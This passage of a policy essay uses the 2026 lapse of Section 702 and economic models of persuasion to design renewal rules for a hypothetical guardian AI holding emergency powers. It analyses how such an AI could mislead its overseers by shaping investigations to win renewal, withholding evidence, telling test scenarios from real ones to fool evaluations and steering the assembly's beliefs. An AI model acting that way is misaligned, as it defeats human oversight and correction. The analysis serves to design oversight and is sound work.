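Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. Republican defections in the House defeated five-year and 18-month extensions, and Congress then extended the law by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension, but the Senate would not take up the bill, which would also have banned a central bank digital currency. The next day Congress extended the law to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111.

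Wyden had wanted an extension of only three weeks. Cotton asked for a longer one, partly because Mark Warner, the committee's leading Democrat and an important negotiator, had just lost his daughter. Wyden gave way after Cotton and Warner agreed to ask the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter, in which Cotton and Warner wrote that they expected publication in time to inform the Senate's debate. Cotton was therefore on record as wanting the opinion released, whatever he thought of Wyden's description of it. The administration had not published it by 15 May, when the 15 days ended.

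On 3 June Wyden set out the court's findings in a classified letter, which senators and their cleared staff could read in a secure office. Two days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's three-year bill. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

### Why Congress refused

The secret opinion probably does not explain the House vote, because newspapers had already reported the court's objections when the House approved the April extension by a wide margin. The larger change between the two votes was in who ran the intelligence agencies. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May, and President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political loyalist, as acting director. House Democrats refused to support any extension while he held the post.

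Some Republicans had another objection. Locke Step writes in the opinion piece *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that nineteen Republicans voted no, and that they did so because the bill did not require warrants. If that count is right, the extension would have passed 217 to 199 with their votes, so the Democrats' quarrel with Trump over Pulte was not enough on its own to defeat it.

Trump then obstructed the renewal himself. On 14 June he wrote that he opposed it unless Congress attached his elections bill. Three days later, after he posted again, Cotton cancelled the confirmation hearing of Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for permanent director. The Senate did not confirm Clayton until 28 July.

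None of these disputes was about how dangerous the country's enemies were. The Democrats' objection to Pulte was still a reasonable ground for refusal, because they did not trust him and the director helps set the rules for searching Americans' messages. But the objection lasted only while he held the post. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by November leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were again asking for renewal.

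This makes a refusal harder to interpret, because the assembly may not have weighed the evidence. Under the example mandate, members might vote against the guardian because they disliked the company that maintained it, then vote for it a year later when another company took over. They would have exercised real control over the guardian without learning whether anyone was still trying to make a pathogen.

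### What the lapse stopped

The lapse stopped very little, because when Congress wrote the expiry date into law, it also provided that any order or directive already in force would continue until its own expiry. The court had given its approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits, and the court can hold companies that refuse in contempt. The court set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

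In mid-November Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites The Intercept. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared internet companies might start refusing to cooperate. His concession deserves more weight than most official statements in the dispute, since it weakened his own case for urgency. Congress seems to have drawn the same conclusion months earlier, as Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to restore the law in mid-July.

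Collection continued despite the lapse, so reviewers cannot learn from the months since June whether the country needs Section 702. Neither a quiet autumn nor an attack would show whether the agencies could do without it.

The real test would come after 17 March, when the government would generally have to apply to the court separately for each target, with a sworn statement of the facts, which it could hardly do for some 350,000 people. Even then, the surveillance might continue on another basis. On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, urged the administration to identify the targets it might lose, look for other ways to watch them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. A list of the targets that could not be watched any other way would be much better evidence that the power is needed than the 60% figure.

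A guardian's orders could outlast its mandate in a similar way. Suppose that in the last week of its term it ordered every suspect laboratory to stay closed for a year. If the mandate's terms left existing orders in force, most of the effects would continue until the following year even if the assembly voted against renewal. This could happen without the guardian intending it. American officials sought the court's approval on the usual annual schedule, which happened to give them almost a full year beyond the original expiry date.

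### The missed deadline for release

The law gave the attorney general and the intelligence director 180 days from the ruling, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told senators in July that he expected to meet the deadline, but the administration published neither. On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff of California accused it of trying to win renewal "while keeping Congress and the public in the dark" and demanded an explanation by 6 November. The opinion was still secret in early December.

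Some of this delay was ordinary. Court rulings on intelligence are often published only after several months, with the sensitive parts blacked out, and the administration was within its legal time limit until September. The Justice Department was also appealing, according to The New York Times, and may have preferred to wait for the outcome. But the law allowed the government to publish a summary that protected secret methods, and officials gave Wired no explanation when asked.

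The outside check largely worked in this dispute. A court independent of the agencies examined their conduct, found a fault and ordered them to fix it. But the court could not ensure that the people voting on renewal, or their constituents, learned of this in time, because the officials who wanted the renewal also controlled publication. Those officials did not need to exaggerate any foreign threat. They could publish the favourable percentage in eight days while keeping the unfavourable ruling classified for more than eight months.

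The same thing could happen under the example mandate even if the assembly hired excellent inspectors. Suppose the inspectors found that the guardian had closed three laboratories without recording a reason, and the guardian objected that publishing the finding would show terrorists how it chooses its targets. The objection might be true, but the assembly could not judge it without seeing the finding. American senators were better placed because they could read the opinion and Wyden's letter behind closed doors, and newspapers found out the main points. A guardian that kept its own files and had no human staff to talk to reporters could keep a finding much more secret.

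### The attempt to renew through the defence bill

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Supporters of Section 702 then tried to renew it before the new members took office. Blanche, Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, asked Congress in a joint letter to act now, and warned that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Warner, who also favours renewal, said attaching it to a larger bill was the only way to renew it this year.

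The officials' warning is hard to reconcile with Clayton's testimony. If collection continues until 17 March, waiting until January or February to vote would not interrupt it unless companies began to refuse in the meantime. Jim Himes, the Connecticut Democrat expected to lead the House Intelligence Committee, gave a more convincing reason for haste. He predicted that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", probably with stricter rules on searching Americans' messages. The new majority therefore gave supporters of the existing law more reason to hurry than the expiry of the court's order did.

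More than two dozen civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. If it were included, members who objected to warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole bill to oppose them. Dick Durbin, the leading Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass this year. In early December negotiators were still working on the final text, and no public version showed whether it would include Section 702.

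## How much a self-supplied threat assessment can tell a reviewer

A guardian's report that the emergency persists is evidence only to the extent that the guardian would have been less likely to send it if the emergency had ended. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the emergency persists divided by its probability if the emergency has ended. A ratio of 1 means the report should not change anyone's mind. A self-supplied assessment can have a ratio close to 1 even when the guardian is honest.

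### From 30% to 32%

Suppose the guardian reports "the emergency persists" in 99% of the years when it does and in 90% of the years when it has ended. The likelihood ratio is 99/90, or 1.1. At the members' starting probability of 30%, the emergency would persist in 30 of every hundred years, and the guardian would report "persists" in 29.7 of those and in 63 of the other 70. The assembly would therefore receive that report in 92.7 years, and it would be true in 29.7 of them, so the report raises the members' probability from 30% to 32%.

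Odds give the same answer faster. The members start at 30 to 70, multiply the first number by 1.1, and get 33 to 70, or 32%. To reach 50%, they would need to multiply by 7/3, or about 2.3. A guardian that still caught 99% of real emergencies would provide that ratio only if it sent false alarms in at most 42% of the years in which the emergency had ended.

The opposite report, "ended", would give the assembly much more information. This guardian reports "ended" in 1% of emergency years and 10% of other years, so it would lower the probability of an emergency from 30% to about 4%. But the assembly would receive it in only seven years out of a hundred.

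A longer report is not stronger evidence just because it is longer. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and shows that neutral signals leave every starting belief unchanged. A signal's effect on beliefs depends only on its likelihood ratios, not its form. A thousand-page dossier that the guardian would have compiled whether or not the threat was real therefore gives a reviewer no more evidence than the one-line notices with which American presidents continue their emergencies.

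The eleven incidents in the guardian's report may also all be unreliable for the same reason. If the guardian invented them, one motive explains all eleven, and if it misclassified them, one faulty criterion does. If each incident has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, treating them as independent would raise the probability from 30% to 55%, enough for a majority that renews at 50%. But a member who has already allowed for invention or misclassification once should not multiply the odds by 1.1 ten more times.

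In practice the members would not know the 90%. To measure it, they would need a record of what the guardian reported in years when the emergency had definitely ended, and there may be no such years. They would have to estimate it from the guardian's goals and what it is able to misreport. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modeling an informed "sender" and a "receiver" who must act on the sender's report.

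### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. In the founding model, Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.

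A numerical example shows why the guardian's reports are vague. Suppose the danger can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the assembly wants powers whose strength matches the danger. The guardian always wants them 0.1 stronger. If the members believed its exact figures, it would add 0.1 to each one, so they cannot believe them. They can believe a report limited to two words, "low" for dangers under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The assembly answers "low" with powers of 0.15 and "high" with powers of 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the guardian wants powers of 0.4, midway between the two, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word for any danger above or below 0.3. If it wanted powers only 0.05 stronger than the assembly did, it could credibly use three words. If it wanted them 0.25 or more stronger, it could convey nothing.

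The assembly can learn even less from the assessment when it votes on renewal, because there are only two outcomes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from an MIT course, points out that if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, its messages carry no information. If any wording made renewal more likely, the guardian would use it every year, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 30%.

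That result assumes that the members know what kind of guardian they have. Suppose they instead think it 80% likely to be honest and accurate, and 20% likely to report "persists" whatever happens. If the threat has ended, the chance of a "persists" report is then 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and the report raises the probability that the threat persists from 30% to 68%. The report would still raise it to 50% if they put the chance of a dishonest guardian as high as three in seven, or about 43%. So the report can be quite informative, but mostly because the members already had confidence in the guardian, which the report cannot supply.

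Even a guardian that always wants renewal might be believable on some questions. Wolitzky gives the example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and its advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, since even a slight preference between the two goods could decide what the seller recommends. Similarly, a guardian might truthfully tell the assembly which of two kinds of laboratory is more dangerous, though not whether either is dangerous enough to justify its powers.

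Some senders also dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models cases between cheap talk and evidence that cannot be falsified, in which the sender is penalized for departing from the truth. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiments on biased recommendations, most subjects showed a limited aversion to lying. Telling the receivers about the expert's incentives could improve communication, but it did not guarantee unbiased advice. The subjects were people, and an AI's training might give it a much stronger aversion or none.

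### Evidence that the assembly can check

A self-supplied threat assessment can tell a reviewer more if the guardian can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or "at least three apples", but may not lie. A sensible buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller might as well reveal everything. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them.

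The guardian has an incentive to make the danger look large, so the assumption least favorable to it is that there is no danger. Suppose it inspected 400 laboratories and sealed a sample and a file at each, in a form that nobody could forge. If it releases eleven files, the members can infer that the other 389 contain nothing alarming, because it would have released any that did.

The assembly may not have time to read 400 files. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst fact shown. An assembly that can study only eleven files will see the eleven most alarming, so it needs to know how many the guardian chose from. Eleven suspicious files out of twenty would be strong evidence of an emergency, but eleven out of four thousand might turn up in any year,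 because some harmless laboratories keep poor records.

The argument from silence fails when the reviewer does not know what evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Jung and Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, drop that assumption. If investors are unsure whether a company's managers have any information, the managers can withhold bad news, because silence may mean that they have nothing to report. The guardian might hold records showing that the last group trying to make a pathogen had disbanded, and the assembly would have no reason to ask for them. Jung and Kwon also found that when investors learn of bad news independently, managers may disclose information they had been holding back. Outside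 evidence could likewise prompt a guardian to disclose more, in addition to whatever it showed directly.

Some true claims are also too complicated to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to understand. The doctor could make the simpler claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that. A guardian AI whose evidence consists of patterns across millions of purchases has the same problem. A reviewer might not be able to follow the evidence, and could not verify the simpler claim that "the emergency persists" without it.

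### Choosing what to find out

A source can also sway a reviewer by choosing what to investigate, even if it reports everything it finds truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and must report the full result of the investigation, but decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run.

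Suppose the guardian takes the prosecutor's place, and the assembly renews its powers whenever the probability that the emergency persists reaches 50%. Without evidence, as before, the powers would lapse. A perfect investigation would win renewal in the 30 years out of a hundred when the emergency persists. But the guardian can win renewal more often with an investigation that always reports "persists" when the emergency persists and also reports it three times in seven when the emergency is over.

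| In 100 years | Emergency persists | Emergency has ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian reports "persists" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Guardian reports "ended" | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

When the assembly receives a "persists" report, the emergency persists in 30 cases out of 60, or exactly 50%, so the assembly renews. It therefore renews in 60% of years, although every member knows that the emergency persists in only 30%. The members reason correctly. They know how the guardian designed its investigation, and their beliefs are right on average, since a 60% chance of believing 50% and a 40% chance of believing zero average out to the original 30%. The guardian does best by falsely reporting "persists" in three of every seven years when the emergency has ended. With fewer false reports it would win fewer renewals. With more, the probability that the emergency persists after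 a "persists" report would fall below 50%, and the assembly would never renew.

Following these reports does not make the members right more often. If they ignored the guardian and always let the power lapse, they would be right in 70 years out of a hundred. If they followed its reports, they would also be right in 70, the 30 when the emergency persists and the 40 when the guardian reports that it has ended. They would make 30 needless renewals instead of 30 mistaken lapses.

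The guardian could do this through ordinary technical choices. It might set the sensitivity of a screening test so that the test flags every real weapons project and also flags vaccine research in three of every seven harmless years, then publish every result. An auditor who compared the published results with the files would find no discrepancy.

The bar for renewal affects how good the evidence will be. The largest share of years in which the guardian can win renewal is the starting probability divided by the bar, here 30% over 50%, or 60 years in a hundred. If the assembly set the bar at 90%, the guardian could win renewal in only 33 years in a hundred, and only three of those renewals would be mistaken. With a bar of 40% it could win 75, of which 45 would be mistaken. The assembly should set the bar according to the harm each kind of error would do, but if it sets a lower one, it should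 expect a report that is worse at separating real threats from false ones. This may partly explain Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much information passes between them, the reverse of what happens with cheap talk. If the bar is already below 30%, as it would be for members who mainly fear blame for an attack, the guardian doesn't need to persuade anyone.

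Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating, including lying, would gain the sender more than this one. So no guardian could get this assembly to renew more than 60% of the time if its members reason correctly. Kamenica (2019) stresses in a later review that the theory concerns people who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. Members who took "persists" at face value would renew in nearly 93 years out of a hundred if the guardian reported it 99% of the time when the threat persists and 90% of the time when it does not.

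### An honest guardian that fears missing a threat

An honest guardian could easily have those same rates. Suppose it reduces everything it has seen to one danger score. The scores follow a bell curve, and their average is just over one standard deviation higher in years when the emergency persists. The score is then useful evidence but far from conclusive, because many scores are plausible in either kind of year.

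Suppose also that its makers trained it to treat a missed emergency as fifteen times as bad as a false alarm, which seems mild when the danger is a pandemic. On that scale, the guardian does the least harm by reporting "persists" whenever it thinks the probability is above one in sixteen, or about 6%. It will catch 99% of real emergencies and send a false alarm in 90% of the years when the emergency has ended. A report of "persists" therefore raises the assembly's estimate that the emergency continues from 30% to only 32%, the same change that a report from a liar with those rates would justify.

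Had the makers treated the two errors as equally bad, the same scores would have led the guardian to report "persists" in 39% of emergency years and 9% of the others. A "persists" report would then raise the probability of an emergency to 64%. But the guardian would miss six real emergencies in ten, so the makers' caution was reasonable. However, a "persists" verdict combines the evidence with that caution, and the assembly cannot separate them. The cautious guardian reports "persists" whether its score supports a probability of 8% or 67%. If the members then add their own caution, they count the harm of a missed emergency twice.

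The assembly should therefore ask the guardian for the probability of the threat instead of a verdict, and weigh the possible harms itself. This doesn't disadvantage an honest guardian, but a deceptive one can falsify a probability as easily as a verdict. The only protection is to score its forecasts over time on questions whose answers later become known.

### Why a quiet year settles little

A year without an outbreak gives members little evidence that the danger has passed if the guardian stops nearly all attacks. Suppose that while the emergency persists there is a 50% chance each year that somebody attempts an attack, and that the guardian stops 98% of attempts. An outbreak then happens in only 1% of emergency years. A quiet year is 99% likely if the emergency persists and certain if it has ended, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 and the probability that the emergency persists falls from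 30% to 29.8%. Without a guardian, a quiet year would be only 50% likely during the emergency, and the probability would fall to 18%.

Milgrom remarks that when a system's failure rate is unknown, a period without failure is good news. With a guardian this effective, a quiet period is very little evidence that the emergency is over. If the emergency either persisted or was over for the whole period, it would take two quiet years without the guardian to lower the probability that it persists from 30% to below 10%, and 135 quiet years with it.

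A quiet year is also weak evidence that the guardian is competent. It would be 99.7% likely if the guardian stopped 98% of attacks, but still 85% likely if the guardian were useless, because the emergency has probably ended and half of emergency years bring no attempt. The ratio of 1.2 only slightly supports a claim of competence that the guardian would probably make with great confidence.

An outbreak, by contrast, would prove that the emergency persisted. Although it would also be the guardian's failure, the members would be more likely to renew its powers than to let them lapse. The year's events can therefore raise the probability of an emergency greatly but lower it by only a fraction of a percentage point.

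This also rules out a remedy Grossman suggests for products whose quality nobody can verify. A car buyer, for example, can ask for a guarantee against breakdowns, which the seller of a bad car will be reluctant to give. But a guarantee against outbreaks would be cheapest for a guardian that had exaggerated the danger, because if nobody is trying to make a pathogen, there will be no outbreak to pay for.

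Attempts that the guardian stops are better evidence than the absence of outbreaks. In this example the guardian stops an attempt in about half of the emergency years, and nobody makes an attempt once the emergency is over, so one proven attempt would show that the emergency was still on when it happened. An attempt would leave suspects, equipment and cultures of the pathogen, but the guardian reaches all of these first. How much they prove depends on whether anyone else can examine them before the guardian has a chance to alter them.

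### Where an AI may not fit the models

Economists built these models for salesmen, managers and prosecutors, and nobody can directly observe how often a prosecutor would mislead a judge. The assembly might be able to estimate this for an AI by running a copy of the guardian on a few hundred invented years in which the emergency had plainly ended, and counting how many times it reported "persists". That would supply the missing 90%, or replace it with a better figure. The test would work only if the copy could not tell an invented year from a real one, and a deceptively aligned guardian would have a strong reason to try to tell them apart.

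Frechette (2017) presents an experimental design that fits this doubt. The sender first chooses a reporting rule, which the receiver sees. After learning the truth, the sender may secretly revise its choice, and the receiver knows only the probability that the message follows the original rule. Suppose the assembly has inspected the guardian and found the three-in-seven rule, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the guardian will drop it and report "persists" regardless. The rate of false reports rises from 43% to 49%. After a "persists" report, the threat is now only 47% likely to persist, so the assembly lets the power lapse. To win renewal, the guardian would have to adopt a stricter rule. If the members put the chance of a secret change above 43%, no rule would persuade them.

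Inspection also helps the guardian, perhaps more than it helps the assembly. If members know that the guardian always wants renewal but cannot see its rule, they should ignore its reports and let the power lapse. Once they can see and trust the three-in-seven rule, they renew in 60% of years and are right no more often than before. To benefit, they have to set the rule themselves, for example by fixing the tests and the definition of an attempt before the year begins. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a comparable practice in medicine, where leading journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling subjects.

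The models also assume a list of possible states of the world that both sides understand. An economist who applied Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI in the LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion* expects drawing up such a list to be practically impossible in most cases. The example mandate has two states, persists and ended, but somebody still has to decide which of them covers a world where no group is building a pathogen and several could start within a month. If the guardian decides that, it can change the answer without altering any evidence.

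The sender in these models also does nothing except send messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar it from changing what the receiver stands to gain or lose. The guardian, however, acts all year. If human inspectors lose their jobs because it does their work, letting its powers lapse becomes more dangerous whether or not the emergency persists.

Finally, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same probability, but in a real assembly the guardian may have helped set it. At the first renewal, members might take their starting figure from human inspectors and intelligence services. By the fifth, they might take it mostly from the guardian's four earlier reports, and if they then updated on the new report, they would be counting much of the same evidence again.

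## Setting the terms of expiry and renewal in advance

Whoever drafts the guardian's mandate must define the emergency, set the length of the term and the majority needed for renewal, and decide what happens on the expiry date. They must also choose a reviewer and list what stops when the powers lapse.

### Defining the emergency

Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress authorised the president to use force against whoever he determined had planned, committed or aided them. The law had no expiry date. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) recounts that members thought the limits on targets and purpose were enough, and that they could revise the law later. Presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times, for action in countries such as Niger, Somalia and Yemen, and have applied it to Islamic State,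 which most legal scholars thought it did not cover. Lauenroth concludes that a time limit is much stronger than a limit on purpose, because the holder of a power can stretch its purpose by interpretation. The 2001 law made this easy by letting the president determine whom it covered. Drafters of a guardian AI's emergency powers can avoid this by defining the emergency through conditions that someone other than the guardian measures.

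The example mandate might provide that the emergency continues only if at least one of the following conditions holds two months before the expiry date. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Who measures it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In the past year a court has accepted physical evidence from human investigators that somebody tried to make a pandemic pathogen | Courts | A guardian that stops plots very early may leave a court nothing to examine |
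| Suppliers fill more than 10 of 200 disguised orders for DNA that they should refuse to sell | Testers whom the assembly hires | It misses any method that needs no purchased DNA |
| Seven of ten biologists judge that five people could make such a pathogen within a year, using goods on open sale | A panel that scientific academies choose | The biologists may have learned what they know from the guardian's reports |

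The court condition measures attempts, and the other two measure opportunities. The mandate needs both kinds of measure, because an effective guardian leaves few attempts to find even if the danger has not passed. The DNA test also settles in advance that if nobody is building a pathogen but several groups could soon start, the situation counts as an emergency for as long as suppliers fill the orders.

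The mere possibility that the danger will return should not be enough to keep emergency powers in force, although France's highest administrative court accepted it after the 2005 riots and El Salvador's cabinet did in 2026. The DNA test also concerns what might happen, but suppliers can pass it, whereas nobody could have shown that riots or gangs would never come back.

South Africa's constitution adds a second requirement, that a declaration of emergency be necessary to restore peace and order (text reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*). The equivalent for the example mandate would be a finding that human inspectors could not contain the danger by themselves. But if the assembly had stopped paying human inspectors, that finding would be true every year.

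Fixed conditions can miss a danger that nobody foresaw, such as a technique that needs no suppliers. To allow for this, the drafter could let the assembly renew the powers when none of the conditions holds, but only once and only by a larger majority than usual.

### The default and the length of the term

Lauenroth argues that the powers should end if the assembly does not vote, and illustrates why with a second American law, the 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted, so the law stayed in force. Had it been due to expire that year, the same House majority could have ended it by refusing to renew it. An expiry date also helps a legislature change a power, because a president who would veto new restrictions on a permanent power has to accept them if the alternative is losing the power.

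The comparison assumes that members would have voted the same way in both situations. They risk little by voting for a repeal they expect to stall, and some might have hesitated if their votes had taken immediate effect. Lauenroth himself thinks letting the 2001 authorisation lapse could have been politically disastrous, and that Congress would have passed a revised version.

The case for letting powers continue is that a legislature can fail to act for reasons unrelated to the danger. Lauenroth concedes that Congress sometimes cannot even find a majority to fund the government, and that interrupting an important security power could be much worse than closing the national parks. He replies that majority rule carries this risk and that a policy should have majority support. That is a good answer when a majority opposes the policy, but it doesn't help when a majority supports the policy and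 is quarrelling about something else, as in the dispute over Section 702.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 combined the two defaults. According to Molloy's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, most of the Act was to expire after two years, with a possible six-month extension, and Parliament had to review it every six months. If members voted against keeping the temporary provisions, ministers had 21 days to end them. If the assembly wants expiry as the default, it can make an accidental lapse less likely by voting two months before the expiry date, which leaves time for a second vote.

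The expiry date should be easy to find. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022), a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze criticise a Canadian law whose powers expired at the end of "the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006". They prefer a Scottish law that named 30 September 2020.

Views differ on how long the term should be. The Better Government Initiative, a British group, told the House of Lords in 2009 that laws passed in a hurry might need more frequent scrutiny. Molloy and colleagues reply that a review is useful only once there is enough information about how the law is working, and note that three to five years is a common interval.

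Suppose the emergency ends at a random moment and does not resume. If the assembly reviews the powers every year and has a four-in-five chance each time of recognising that the emergency is over, the powers will outlast it by nine months on average. Six of those months are the wait for the next review, and the other three arise because the assembly sometimes misses the change. If it holds hurried reviews every six months, with only a one-in-five chance each time, the average rises to 27 months. The six-monthly reviews would need a one-in-two chance to match the annual ones. With a five-year term, the powers would last an average of 30 months too long even if the assembly never made a mistake.

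By this measure, one year is a sensible term for the example mandate, provided the assembly can carry out a serious review that often. If it can't, it should lengthen the term or, better, pay for more reviewers. Lauenroth leaves open whether expiry should fall in an election year, when voters can put pressure on members, or far from one, when members may deliberate more calmly. If the main worry is members' fear of blame, a date far from an election seems preferable.

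### How large a majority

In his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*, the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed that the longer an emergency lasts, the more votes its extension should need. A simple majority could sustain it for the first two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the legislature, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. A government that wanted a long emergency would therefore have to persuade a good part of the opposition.

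South Africa has a milder version. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. According to the constitutional text on Acts Online, the first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members and every later one needs at least 60%. An emergency cannot last longer than three months and 21 days without the larger majority. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

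Under the example mandate, a rising majority requirement would force the guardian to supply better evidence. Suppose the probability of an emergency that each member requires before voting to renew varies, with these thresholds spread evenly between 20% and 80%. A simple majority would then vote to renew at a probability of 50%, a 60% majority at 56% and an 80% majority at 68%. A guardian that designed its investigation as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does could win renewal in 60 years out of a hundred under a simple majority, but only 44 under the 80% rule. Needless renewals would fall from 30 to 14.

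Requiring a larger majority for each renewal stops helping if nearly all members have a very low bar for renewing. El Salvador's assembly approved its November extension with 57 of 60 votes, or 95%, which would satisfy even Ackerman's last step. The requirement protects against a guardian that persuades a narrow majority, but it does little in an assembly whose members all fear blame for an attack.

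The 80% rule also lets a minority, as few as 21 members out of a hundred, end the powers during a real emergency. The usual justification for this risk is that emergencies seldom last, so a long one deserves more suspicion. A guardian adds another reason, because its influence over what the assembly knows probably grows with each term.

The rule should also specify whether the required percentage is of all members or only of those who vote. South Africa counts all members. The American House renewed Section 702 in January 2018 by 256 votes to 164, which is 61% of the votes but only 59% of its 435 members, so the renewal would have failed under South Africa's 60% rule for later extensions. When all members are counted, staying away has the same effect as voting against renewal. That could suit a member who doubts the case but does not want to be on record as opposing it.

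Governments can avoid a strict majority by using another law. The Minerva Center's *Emergency Laws and Regulations in South Africa* (2016) describes a second route, under the Disaster Management Act, which allows declarations that last three months and that the government can extend. South Africa used that route during the Covid-19 pandemic. An opposition party's challenge, *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, reached the Supreme Court of Appeal and concerned, among other things, whether the state of disaster was in effect a state of emergency. Egypt avoided its limit on renewals by declaring new emergencies. The example mandate could close both routes by requiring, for any later grant of the same powers under any law, the majority that the next renewal would have needed.

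The assembly might also rewrite the terms halfway through the year. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, discuss whether constitutions should forbid amendments during an emergency. Leaders are often at their most popular in a crisis (George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after September 11), and such a ban can stop them from exploiting the crisis. But it can also stop a legislature from adapting to it. A compromise for the example mandate would let the assembly tighten the terms at any time but delay any loosening until after the next election.

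### The reviewer and the report before the vote

Several bodies could conduct the review. The assembly answers to voters but fears blame. Judges have less reason to fear voters but often defer to governments in national security cases. Experts may understand the evidence better than either, but voters cannot remove them. Molloy and colleagues add that agencies that carry out a law are often asked to review it, because they have the data, and tend to present it favourably. Under the example mandate, the guardian would be reviewing its own work.

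The obvious solution is for an independent reviewer to examine the evidence and the assembly to vote. Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law itself require the review and specify its subject, timing, reviewer and procedure. Their model is the British law of 2011 that replaced control orders. It requires the minister to appoint an independent person to review the law's operation each calendar year and report to the minister, who must then lay the report before Parliament.

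That model needs several changes for a guardian. The assembly should appoint the reviewer, since the officials who run the programme may favour renewal. The reviewer should report whether the emergency persists under the mandate's conditions, as well as how the powers have operated. The report should go directly to the assembly and the public by a fixed date. In the Section 702 dispute, officials who wanted renewal could hold back a critical ruling until after the vote. If the mandate made any renewal invalid without a published report, the guardian's supporters would have a reason to get it published on time. Opponents could then try to delay it, so the reviewer's budget and access should not depend on the assembly's votes during the year.

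The independent report should also come out before the guardian's own. Otherwise the reviewer might spend the year checking the guardian's eleven incidents and never ask what the guardian left out.

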